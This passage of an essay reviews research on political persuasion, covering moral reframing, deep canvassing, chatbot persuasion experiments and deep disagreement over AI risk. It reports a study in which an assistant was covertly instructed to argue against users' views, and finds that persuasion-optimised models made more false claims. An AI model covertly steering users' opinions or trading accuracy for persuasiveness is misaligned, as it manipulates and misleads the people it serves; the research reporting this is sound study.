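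This result is weaker evidence for fitting the message to conservatives than it first appears. The whole sample gained 6 points and Republicans gained 7, so everyone else must have gained nearly as much. A message that works by appealing to values conservatives hold more strongly should have done noticeably less for Democrats. Perhaps it worked because Americans of both parties like national parks. The writing task may have helped too, because people who write out reasons for a view partly persuade themselves, and the comparison group did no task. Goldwert and colleagues tried to check two weeks later whether the effects had lasted, but only a quarter of the participants came back.

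The two megastudies agree more than their results on donations suggest. In both, some messages worked on average, and the gains were modest. Neither gives much reason to think an advocate needs to know a reader's party before choosing a message.

### What do conservatives care about most?

The usual approach assumes that an advocate who knows someone is conservative also knows which values to appeal to. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Red, blue, and morally alike* by asking people about their values. In three experiments with 3,455 participants, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Climate messages tailored to each person's top value modestly increased concern, support for policies and the belief that action can help, across the political spectrum. Messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among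 moderates and conservatives.

This doesn't contradict moral foundations theory, because the theory compares conservatives with liberals and says little about how one conservative ranks his own values. Here are some invented weights of the kind in the model of opinion, adding up to 1 for each person:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
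| Conservative | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Purity matters more to this conservative than to the liberal, as the theory predicts, but care still matters nearly twice as much to him as purity does. An advocate who appeals to what matters most to him will therefore send a message about people who get hurt, not the message about purity that his difference from liberals would suggest.

However, a value with less weight can sometimes work better. In the model, the change in someone's attitude is the weight of a consideration multiplied by how far the message moves their judgement on it. Suppose the conservative has often heard that climate change hurts children, so another message about it moves that judgement by only 5 points. The gain is 0.28 × 5, or 1.4 points. If he has never thought of pollution as defiling something sacred, a purity message might move that judgement by 20 points,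 for a gain of 0.15 × 20, or 3 points. It would gain nothing if he found the idea silly. This might explain how a vivid purity message could succeed in one study while wrong guesses about people's values did harm in another, but nobody has tested that. Feinberg and Willer did measure how original people found the military articles, and originality explained nothing further once they accounted for the belief that the military promotes fairness.

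An advocate can learn a person's top value by asking, which is practical in a doorstep conversation or for a chatbot but not on a billboard. When she can't ask, these results support appealing to care rather than guessing the person's top value from their party.

### Is it really the values?

When reframing works, it may not be because the argument fits the audience's morals. In *The Puzzle of Moral Foundations Theory*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill thinks the evidence that cultures differ in their moral psychology is weak at best and the theoretical case for reframing is flawed. He considers three explanations for why reframing still seems to work that don't depend on moral foundations theory.

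One explanation is that people are persuaded when they feel that a message shares their values, whether or not the theory has correctly identified those values. In a 2017 experiment by Christopher Wolsko, reframing made conservatives more favourable to the environment by making the message's values feel more similar to their own. But one of the questions he used to measure this similarity asked whether the message came from someone who thinks as they do, which concerns the speaker rather than the message's values.

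Perhaps readers use a message's values to guess who is speaking. Fielding and colleagues found in 2020 that changing only the source of a message changed people's support for a carbon tax. They suggested that Republicans who read an unsigned environmental message full of conservative values assume a Republican wrote it. In another study that year, a message with conservative values rarely changed conservatives' environmental attitudes when it was attributed to a liberal source.

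The third possibility is that familiar moral language is easier to read, and people are more inclined to believe what they can take in easily. Butterfill doesn't think the evidence establishes any of the three, and they could all be partly right. Feinberg and Willer accept that all three play some role but think the match with people's morals matters most.

Their best evidence is their language experiment. They asked participants directly how much they valued fairness. The fairness article raised support by 0.48 points among those who valued it highly and had no clear effect on the others. But those who valued fairness highly were also more liberal, so the article may have persuaded them because they took the writer for a fellow liberal. *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations* reports that liberals considered climate messages about care and fairness more credible, and that this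 credibility accounted for some of the messages' effect. Credibility mattered less for conservatives.

It matters to advocates which explanation is right. If reframing works because the argument matches people's values, the critic's appeal to fair competition should help persuade the free-market believer even though he knows who she is. If it works because readers guess that the author is on their side, it will help an anonymous leaflet but do little for her. Most of the experiments used unsigned articles, so they don't show which result she should expect.

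### Lakoff's objection

George Lakoff, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose work influenced Feinberg and Willer, agrees that liberals and conservatives reason from different moral outlooks. But his 2004 book *Don't Think of an Elephant!* gives nearly the opposite advice, that advocates should speak from their own values to strengthen those values in the many people who hold some of each outlook. Lakoff argues that a politician who uses the other side's language evokes the other side's way of seeing the issue, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. His best-known example is the phrase "tax relief", which presents tax as an affliction. A Democrat who promises fairer tax relief has already accepted that view of tax.

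Lakoff's example concerns a phrase that contains the opponent's conclusion. The loyalty article on same-sex marriage contains no such phrase, since it uses patriotism to support marriage rights and concedes nothing against them. But his worry still applies to the weights in the model. Each time an advocate argues from purity, her audience gets some practice in judging policies by purity, and on the next issue purity may favour the other side. The health care article may have won some conservatives over to ObamaCare, but it did so by describing uninsured people as unclean, and a reader who absorbed that might be less willing to live near a clinic for the poor.

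There is a little evidence that a reframed message may weaken support among existing supporters who also see it. In the marriage study, liberals who read the loyalty article were 0.44 points less supportive than liberals who read the fairness one. However, that gap only just reached significance, and neither group differed clearly from the liberals who read about skiing. Coppock and his co-authors found that opinion pieces barely changed readers' views on subjects the articles didn't discuss, which suggests that one article won't change anyone's moral outlook.

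Lakoff describes the effects of years of repetition, which no single article could show. To test his claim, researchers would have to give people purity arguments for a liberal policy repeatedly over several months, then ask how much purity matters to them and what they think about an unrelated issue where purity favours conservatives. Until someone does this, his objection is a stronger reason for a movement to be careful about its regular slogans than for someone speaking once to a sceptical audience to avoid appealing to that audience's values.

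### What would reconcile the studies?

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because they make different comparisons. A reframed message can, without contradiction, be much more persuasive than one that offends its audience, slightly more persuasive than a neutral one, and about equally persuasive to both parties. The remaining disagreement is hard to settle by comparing existing studies because they differ in too many ways at once.

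Researchers could run a better experiment by asking people to rank their values a few weeks beforehand, so the questions would no longer be fresh in their minds. They would then randomly give each person no message, a plain factual argument, an argument from the person's own top value, or an argument from the value their party membership suggests. Each argument would also carry, at random, the name of a group on the person's side, a group on the other side, or no name.

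| If reframing works because… | The results should show… |
|---|---|
| the argument fits a person's own values | His top value beats the guessed one, whoever signs the message |
| readers take the author for an ally | The advantage shrinks once the message carries a name |
| it avoids a clash | The plain argument does as well as the argument from his top value |
| the argument is new to the audience | The less familiar argument wins, whichever value it uses |

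Detecting a two-point difference between any two of these messages would take about 3,500 people in each group, more than three times as many as Feinberg and Willer had in all four experiments together. The researchers should also test several issues, including some that people have rarely argued about. Most Americans in the experiments must already have had an opinion on climate change after hearing about it for decades, whereas the argument that making English the official language protects immigrants was probably new to most of the liberals who read it.

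## Does it help to listen first and fit the argument to the person?

Canvassers on a doorstep can ask people what they value, which the writer of a leaflet has to guess. In deep canvassing, they hold long conversations in which they listen without judging and both sides share experiences, so they learn what a voter believes before they argue for anything.

KFF Health News' *Abortion Rights Advocates Try to Change Opinions With Deeply Personal Conversations* describes a conversation in Windham, Maine, in late 2021. Sarah Mahoney, a volunteer for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and campaigns for abortion rights, asks Kerry Kelchner to rate her support for access to abortion from 0 to 10, where 10 means anyone should be able to get one for any reason. Kelchner says 7. Mahoney asks what shaped her views and whether she knows anyone who has had an abortion. Kelchner says her mother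 had one because her parents were young and not ready for a second baby. Mahoney replies that she had one herself in her early twenties, when she wanted a family but wasn't ready. She asks for the rating again, and it is still 7. She then asks when Kelchner would say that someone shouldn't have the right to an abortion, and Kelchner can't think of a case. Mahoney asks if that makes her a 10, and Kelchner says yes.

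Mahoney's story didn't change Kelchner's rating, but her question about exceptions did. The question worked like a friendlier form of Socratic questioning, because Kelchner looked for a premise that would justify stopping three points short of 10 and found none. Still, giving a 10 to a volunteer who has just suggested that number is poor evidence of a lasting change. Later that day, Chris, who opposed abortion except after sexual assault, rated himself a 4. He said that if his teenage daughter got pregnant, the decision would be hers and he might not even try to change her mind. That sounds like a premise for supporting abortion rights, but his rating stayed at 4.

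The visits that researchers have tested follow a similar order. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes one about immigrants who live in the United States without permission. The canvasser knocks unannounced and asks for the voter's view on a policy and what he sees on each side of the question. She then tells a story about an immigrant she knows, or about herself if she is one, and asks him about a time when someone showed him compassion when he really needed it. She doesn't criticise anything he says, even if it is hostile to immigrants, and she asks questions that encourage him to work out for himself what the stories imply. She waits until after this to correct common misconceptions, explain her own view and ask whether his has changed. The visit takes about ten minutes.

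The canvassers first tried several prompts. One asked voters about a time they had shown someone compassion, but the canvassers felt that this did less to help voters understand immigrants. Perhaps voters can imagine an immigrant's situation more easily when they remember needing help than when they remember giving it. In the model of opinion, asking about a time of need is meant to give more weight to compassion, which voters already value, without asking them to accept a new moral premise.

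### The study that *Science* retracted

In December 2014, *Science* published an experiment by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, who reported that doorstep conversations had raised support for gay equality. The following May, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) pointed out in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* that the first round of answers was statistically indistinguishable from those in a national survey, and that the later changes looked like perfectly regular random noise. They argued that such irregularities together suggested the data did not come from the survey LaCour and Green described.

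McNutt (2015) withdrew the paper nine days later in *Editorial retraction*. LaCour's lawyer had confirmed that participants never received the payments described in the paper and that its funding statement was untrue. LaCour had also not produced the original data. Green agreed to the retraction, but LaCour did not. According to PBS, LaCour denied the claims but said he couldn't prove his case because the original data no longer existed.

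In June 2015, Broockman and Kalla ran their own experiment, in which 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters in Miami. The county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners feared a backlash. Canvassers asked a randomly chosen half of the voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and linked this to the experience of transgender people. They talked to the other half about recycling. Afterwards, the first group felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100, and the two groups still differed three months later. The researchers presented their surveys as a general university poll with dozens of unrelated questions, so voters had little reason to give the answers a canvasser would have liked.

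At first, the conversations seemed to have no effect on support for the law itself. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", which the canvassers had explained to the other group. When they added a definition to the question six weeks after the visits, the group that had talked about transgender people was more supportive of the law than the recycling group. Some voters may have opposed transgender people without realising the law was about them.

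### Stories or arguments?

The Miami visits combined stories, arguments, a video and a definition, so nobody could tell which part mattered. Kalla and Broockman's 2019 paper reports three further experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. In the first, during the 2018 election campaign, canvassers in Tennessee and California had one of three randomly assigned conversations: the full visit about immigration, a shorter version with the arguments and corrections but no exchange of stories, or a minute's conversation on another subject.

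| Topic | What the conversation included besides arguments | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | Stories from voter and canvasser, and a video | 0.16 |
| Immigration | Stories from voter and canvasser | 0.08 |
| Immigration | Nothing | 0.02 (could be zero) |
| Transgender people, four other cities | Stories from voter and canvasser, and a story on video | 0.08 |
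| Transgender people, same four cities | A story on video | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, by phone | Stories from voter and canvasser | 0.04 |

An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is between two and three points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. These averages include people who identified themselves at the door and then declined to talk. The effect on those who did talk was larger, at 0.12 for the full immigration visit. That visit raised the average share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported from 29% to 33%. Its effects lasted about four and a half months, even though President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants heading for the border.

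The arguments alone did almost nothing, which is surprising because opposing groups in survey experiments usually move a few points towards an argument. Timing may be part of the reason. The first follow-up came at least four days after the visit, when much of a small effect would have faded. The experiment also wasn't precise enough to rule out a gain of about a point from the arguments.

A sceptic could say that the stories helped only by making the visits longer, since the full visits averaged 11 minutes and the shorter ones five. Kalla and Broockman reply that adding other material to the shorter visits would have created a different problem, because that material might have been weak. They also point to their second experiment, in which visits of about ten and a half minutes did no better than visits of under eight, though they admit it could have missed a meaningful difference.

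The second experiment casts doubt on the idea that canvassers succeed by finding out what each voter believes. In the shorter version, canvassers mostly didn't ask for voters' stories or tell their own. They showed a video in which a transgender woman recalled a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet until other customers stepped in. This worked about as well as the version with everyone's stories. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) then dropped two of the usual prompts in three field studies, including the one that asks voters to recall a similar experience of their own. The effects were no smaller, so hearing about the other group's experiences was enough. Kalla told The Assembly, a North Carolina news site, that "the most important story is the canvassers', their personal story".

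So persuasion doesn't seem to require voters to tell their own stories, but listening may still help. In the 2019 experiments, every version that worked combined stories with patient, uncritical attention, and nobody tried telling the stories without it. A voter who expects a stranger to condemn him may not stay to hear a story.

### Arguing from the values a voter reveals

An earlier study found that long canvassing conversations didn't change people's views on abortion. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla, Levine and Broockman tested a version in which canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England listened for the moral values that a voter kept returning to, then built their appeal around those values. If a voter talked mostly about families looking after their own, for example, a canvasser might tell her story as one about a family making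 a difficult decision together.

This is a form of moral reframing in which the canvasser doesn't have to infer anyone's values from their party. The experiment involved 52 canvassers and 1,034 voters. The researchers report large effects on people's interest in taking action and some evidence that views on policy changed too. Planned Parenthood, which dates the study to 2018, makes bolder claims on its website, saying that the conversations increase support for its policies and make people more likely to complete an action, such as calling a senator. However, it is easier to interest people in calling a senator than to get them to call.

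The contrast with the earlier failure suggests that tailoring made the difference, but the studies may have differed in other ways, such as the canvassers' skill or the voters' starting views. A canvasser can also raise interest in action among people who already agree with her. Kelchner was a 7 before Mahoney spoke to her, so getting her to write letters would be a success for the campaign, but it wouldn't show that the conversation had persuaded an opponent. The result on policy views is more relevant to persuading people who start from different assumptions, and it is weaker than the result on interest in action. Reinero and colleagues also got only modest gains when they matched written climate messages to each person's top value.

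### Handing the conversation to a language model

A language model is useful for testing one element of persuasion at a time because it can hold thousands of conversations in a consistent style. A human canvasser can't switch between eight theories of persuasion on request, and her mood, accent and experience affect every visit. Argyle and colleagues compare the model to a well-trained assistant who plays a part in a laboratory experiment.

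In a May 2024 study of immigration and teachers' politics, Argyle and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to try to persuade people in four ways. One group read a single general message, and another read a message tailored to their background and politics. A third had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case. A fourth had a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing instead of giving them reasons. Argyle and colleagues expected each method to work better than the one before. But the first three did about equally well, and the interview often did worst. On immigration, the interview had no clear effect.

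The interviewer had responded only to what people brought up and offered no information or arguments. People who go to a counsellor about drinking usually already have reasons to stop, which the counsellor can draw out, but someone who is content with his views on immigration may have few reasons to change them, however well anyone listens.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports much larger experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Others read a 200-word message instead. Conversation moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than the message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 3.6 points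 (52%) further with GPT-4.5. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Argyle and colleagues had found no clear gain from conversation, but the two results may be compatible. Their messages moved people by about 3 points, and a 41% advantage would add about 1.2 points to that. They estimated that they couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed an advantage of that size.

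Both teams found that personal data helped little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring what the model said to the person. One gave the model the person's starting score and written explanation of their view, and the other two added details such as age, gender and party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

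The researchers also randomly gave the models one of eight instructions about how to argue. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more. Instructions to use moral reframing or deep canvassing did worse than the plain one.

This doesn't show that deep canvassing fails on doorsteps. If the canvasser's personal story is what matters most, a chatbot is at a disadvantage, because it can only borrow or invent stories about, say, a mother's abortion or crossing a border. The poor result for moral reframing is harder to dismiss, since a chatbot can appeal to loyalty or fairness as easily as a columnist can. But the researchers told the model to try this on hundreds of British issues, and on many of them the audience's values may not have been what stood in the way of persuasion.

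### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 checkable claims in these conversations. The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive usually also made them produce more claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so something else about those conversations may also have helped.

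Many of the extra claims were false. A version of GPT-4o with web search, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all claims accurate. The share was lower for the most persuasive models when they had instructions to use facts.

| Model (2025) | Accurate claims with other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March version | 78% | 62% |
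| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The researchers estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. People would move 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 in a typical conversation, and those who had started out disagreeing would move 26.5. Each conversation would contain about 22 claims, roughly 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

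Lying doesn't appear to make AI models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, when the number of claims was the same, having more false ones wasn't associated with greater persuasion either. The falsehoods look like a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can get right. One training method even made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. A careful human advocate could therefore use the same approach by bringing more relevant facts and checking them.

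Still, most people can't check 22 claims in nine minutes, so they have to take most of them on trust. The method works partly because people trust the model, and that trust is sometimes misplaced.

### Is it about answering the person's own reasons?

Two well-known experiments seem more favourable to tailoring. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and three colleagues reported on 900 Americans who had each debated a topic online with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. The odds of a participant moving towards their opponent's side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. If the human had a 50% chance of moving the participant, GPT-4 would have a chance of about 64%. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

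The 81% figure is weaker evidence for using personal data than it seems, because it compares GPT-4 with the personal details to a human without them. It also has a wide margin of error, from about 26% to 161%. How much the details themselves added to GPT-4's performance is less certain. The far larger British experiments measured that effect directly and found it was very small.

The other experiment used more specific information than demographic details. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (*Science*, 2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds. People's confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. The result has held up well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political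 views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

The evidence a person gives for a belief reveals his premises more directly than his age or party does. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave won't be impressed by an article on how many people NASA employed. Explaining why the flag seems to wave addresses the premise his belief depends on. If this is why conversation persuades better than a written message, the old advice to listen first and fit the argument to the person is right, and advocates have mostly been tailoring their arguments to the wrong facts about their audience.

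Hackenburg and colleagues' simplest form of tailoring gave the model the person's own written reasons before the conversation, and this added less than a point. But people could also tell the untailored model their reasons as they talked, so the comparison measures only the benefit of knowing them beforehand. A written message is a better comparison because its author never learns the person's reasons, and it did about three points worse than conversation.

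Something other than tailoring could explain those three points, though. A nine-minute conversation can include many more claims than a 200-word message, and people may pay more attention when they have to reply. To test this, researchers could compare conversations that answer a person's own reasons with ones that answer another participant's reasons, keeping the number of facts the same. If the second kind did nearly as well, the quantity of information would explain most of the advantage. Conspiracy theories would be a good subject for this because believers differ so much in the evidence they rely on, but a dispute over values might give a different result.

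### When the listener didn't come to talk about it

In nearly all the chatbot experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to raise the subject. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, in August 2026, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant looked for natural chances to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of these two groups also had a single open conversation in which a chatbot argued against their view.

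| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points out of 100 | about 1 | about 12 |
| Change in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The researchers surveyed participants right after the open conversation, when its effect was strongest. If only a third to a half of that effect remained after ten days, as Coppock estimates for written messages, it would still be three to five times as large as the covert effect.

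The models could persuade people. In a separate survey, a single conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. But the covert assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

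Rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive the arguments at about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used the first four weeks to predict whose conversations would offer the most openings. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be too weak to persuade. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rarely told the covert assistant why they held their views, because they had come to talk about something else.

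A more determined company might have a larger effect, since the researchers kept the assistant restrained to avoid suspicion and changed only its instructions, not its training. But they also picked an issue on which they expected views to shift easily, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. They expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects, though even one point could matter in a close election.

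The covert group still thought the assistant was slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade them than people who had the unmodified version did, and they were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Canvassers also have trouble getting people to listen, and in the immigration experiment they reached only about 30% of the voters on their lists. But they began by asking about immigration, and around 70% of the people they reached for the full visit stayed to the end.

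## What can be done when two sides share almost no premises?

A canvasser listens to a voter hoping to find a belief she can build on. The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that in some disputes there is no such belief, and that argument is then impossible, not just difficult.

Fogelin starts with two people running errands. One says he wants to pick up the fish last. The other says they should leave the supermarket until last, or the ice cream will melt. These reasons work because both people know the local roads and prefer fresh fish, without having to say so. People also need a shared way of settling disputes. If two baseball fans disagree about who hit more triples last year, they can look it up, and he thinks it is a waste of time to argue with a fan who won't accept the record book.

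The idea of deep disagreement comes from *On Certainty*, notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in his last years. He thought that people can question some things only because they leave others alone, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. Fogelin calls these fixed points framework propositions, and he calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between them. A disagreement can be bitter or endless without being deep. A stubborn person who rejects reasons he would accept with less at stake still shares premises with his opponent. In a deep disagreement, both people may be unbiased, consistent and well informed.

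Two people can agree on when a fetus's heartbeat begins, and that human life is sacred, and still disagree about abortion because they disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Fogelin sees the same kind of disagreement in the dispute over racial quotas. Opponents of quotas assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that one group can have a claim against another, and statistics can't show which assumption is right.

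Fogelin thinks the obvious remedy, bringing the hidden premise into the open and arguing about it, fails because the premise belongs to a system of beliefs that support each other. A woman who believes that a soul enters the egg at conception relies on revelation, tradition and faith, so a critic who questions that belief soon has to question those too. Fogelin quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", as when missionaries convert people.

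Fogelin didn't think such disagreements were common, and other philosophers have questioned whether they are hopeless. Andrew Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, thought people could create common ground by arguing, so they didn't need to start with it. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agreed with Fogelin that unresolvable disagreements are possible. Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asked how the two sides could tell that their disagreement was deep. A dispute that has lasted for years may be deep, or both sides may have missed the belief that would settle it, and they can only find out by continuing to look.

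Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argued that reason can resolve a deep disagreement by leading both people to suspend judgement. That outcome is useful to an advocate, because someone who goes from being sure that AI is harmless to having no idea has a reason to want precautions, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Larry Wright separates two of Fogelin's claims, that argument can't settle certain disputes and that nothing rational can. The first could be true without the second, because people also change their minds when they see something happen.

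Suppose Nora wants to persuade Sam to support a law that would make AI companies submit new models to outside safety testers before release. Sam opposes the law, and they disagree about more than why companies issue warnings. Nora trusts careful reasoning about machines that nobody has built yet. Sam thinks clever people have reasoned many times that the world was about to end, and he only counts what has already happened.

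### Looking for a belief that would change both minds

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux. A crux is a belief that someone's position depends on, so that changing the belief would change the position. A double crux is a crux for both people, and one that they disagree about. Nora and Sam could look for one like this:

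1. They agree on exactly what they are disputing. "Is AI dangerous?" is too vague, so they choose "Should the law require outside tests before release?"
2. Each privately lists the beliefs behind their answer. Nora writes that AI could escape human control, and that outside testers would catch dangers the company had missed. Sam writes that governments are slow, and that outside testers would find nothing new.
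3. Each imagines being wrong about every item. Sam would still oppose the law if governments were quick, so their slowness isn't a crux for him. But he would support it if outside testers often found serious dangers that companies had missed. Nora would drop the law if they never did.
4. They compare lists, find that both positions depend on what outside testers would find, and decide how to check. They could look at ten models that companies and outsiders have both tested, after saying what result would change their minds.

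Nora and Sam no longer need to agree on whether to trust reasoning about future machines. But the method fails if their lists don't overlap. If Nora would want the law no matter how little the testers found, and Sam would oppose it no matter how much they found, the two have no double crux.

The best-documented search for such beliefs took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were not. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the unworried group were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The worried group were mostly AI safety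 researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median participant spent 80 hours on it in the unworried group and 31 hours in the worried group. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

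| Median forecast | Unworried | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
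| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited government and public reactions to AI that spring rather than the other side's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they had similar fears about the next thousand years.

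The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

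Some invented numbers show why even a good question may do so little:

| | Chance that testers find these abilities | Risk estimate now | If they do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 60% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Unworried person | 10% | 2% | 11% | 1% |
| Gap | | 18 points | 19 points | 4 points |

A finding that the abilities exist would alarm both people and leave them as far apart as before. They would move closer only if the testers found nothing. Each person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is, as Sam's did before the chief's warning. So if both people gave the finding the same probability, and the worried person would stay the more worried either way, they should expect the gap to stay the same size on average. They can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree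 about how likely each answer is.

The two groups also had mostly different cruxes. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), while the unworried group cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the unworried group, but its members said they would respond to real demonstrations, which is the kind of change Wright's distinction allows for. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

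Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to beliefs that aren't about AI. The unworried group started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This looks a lot like a clash of framework propositions. However, the study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and less committed people might have changed their views more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

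### What happened to the forecasts

The 2023 project followed a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

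Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following period, with superforecasters' predictions furthest behind and experts' closer but still too slow.

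Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw. These results therefore don't settle the argument about extinction.

Events seem to have brought experts and superforecasters closer on how much AI will matter, although four months of discussion about risk had not brought them closer on extinction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a panel that rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Superforecasters now expect human-level AI slightly earlier than experts do.

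The old risk figures are out of date too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These figures can't show whether either side has changed its mind about extinction, because the experts are a broader group than the worried participants of 2023 and the question also covers disasters short of extinction.

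### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

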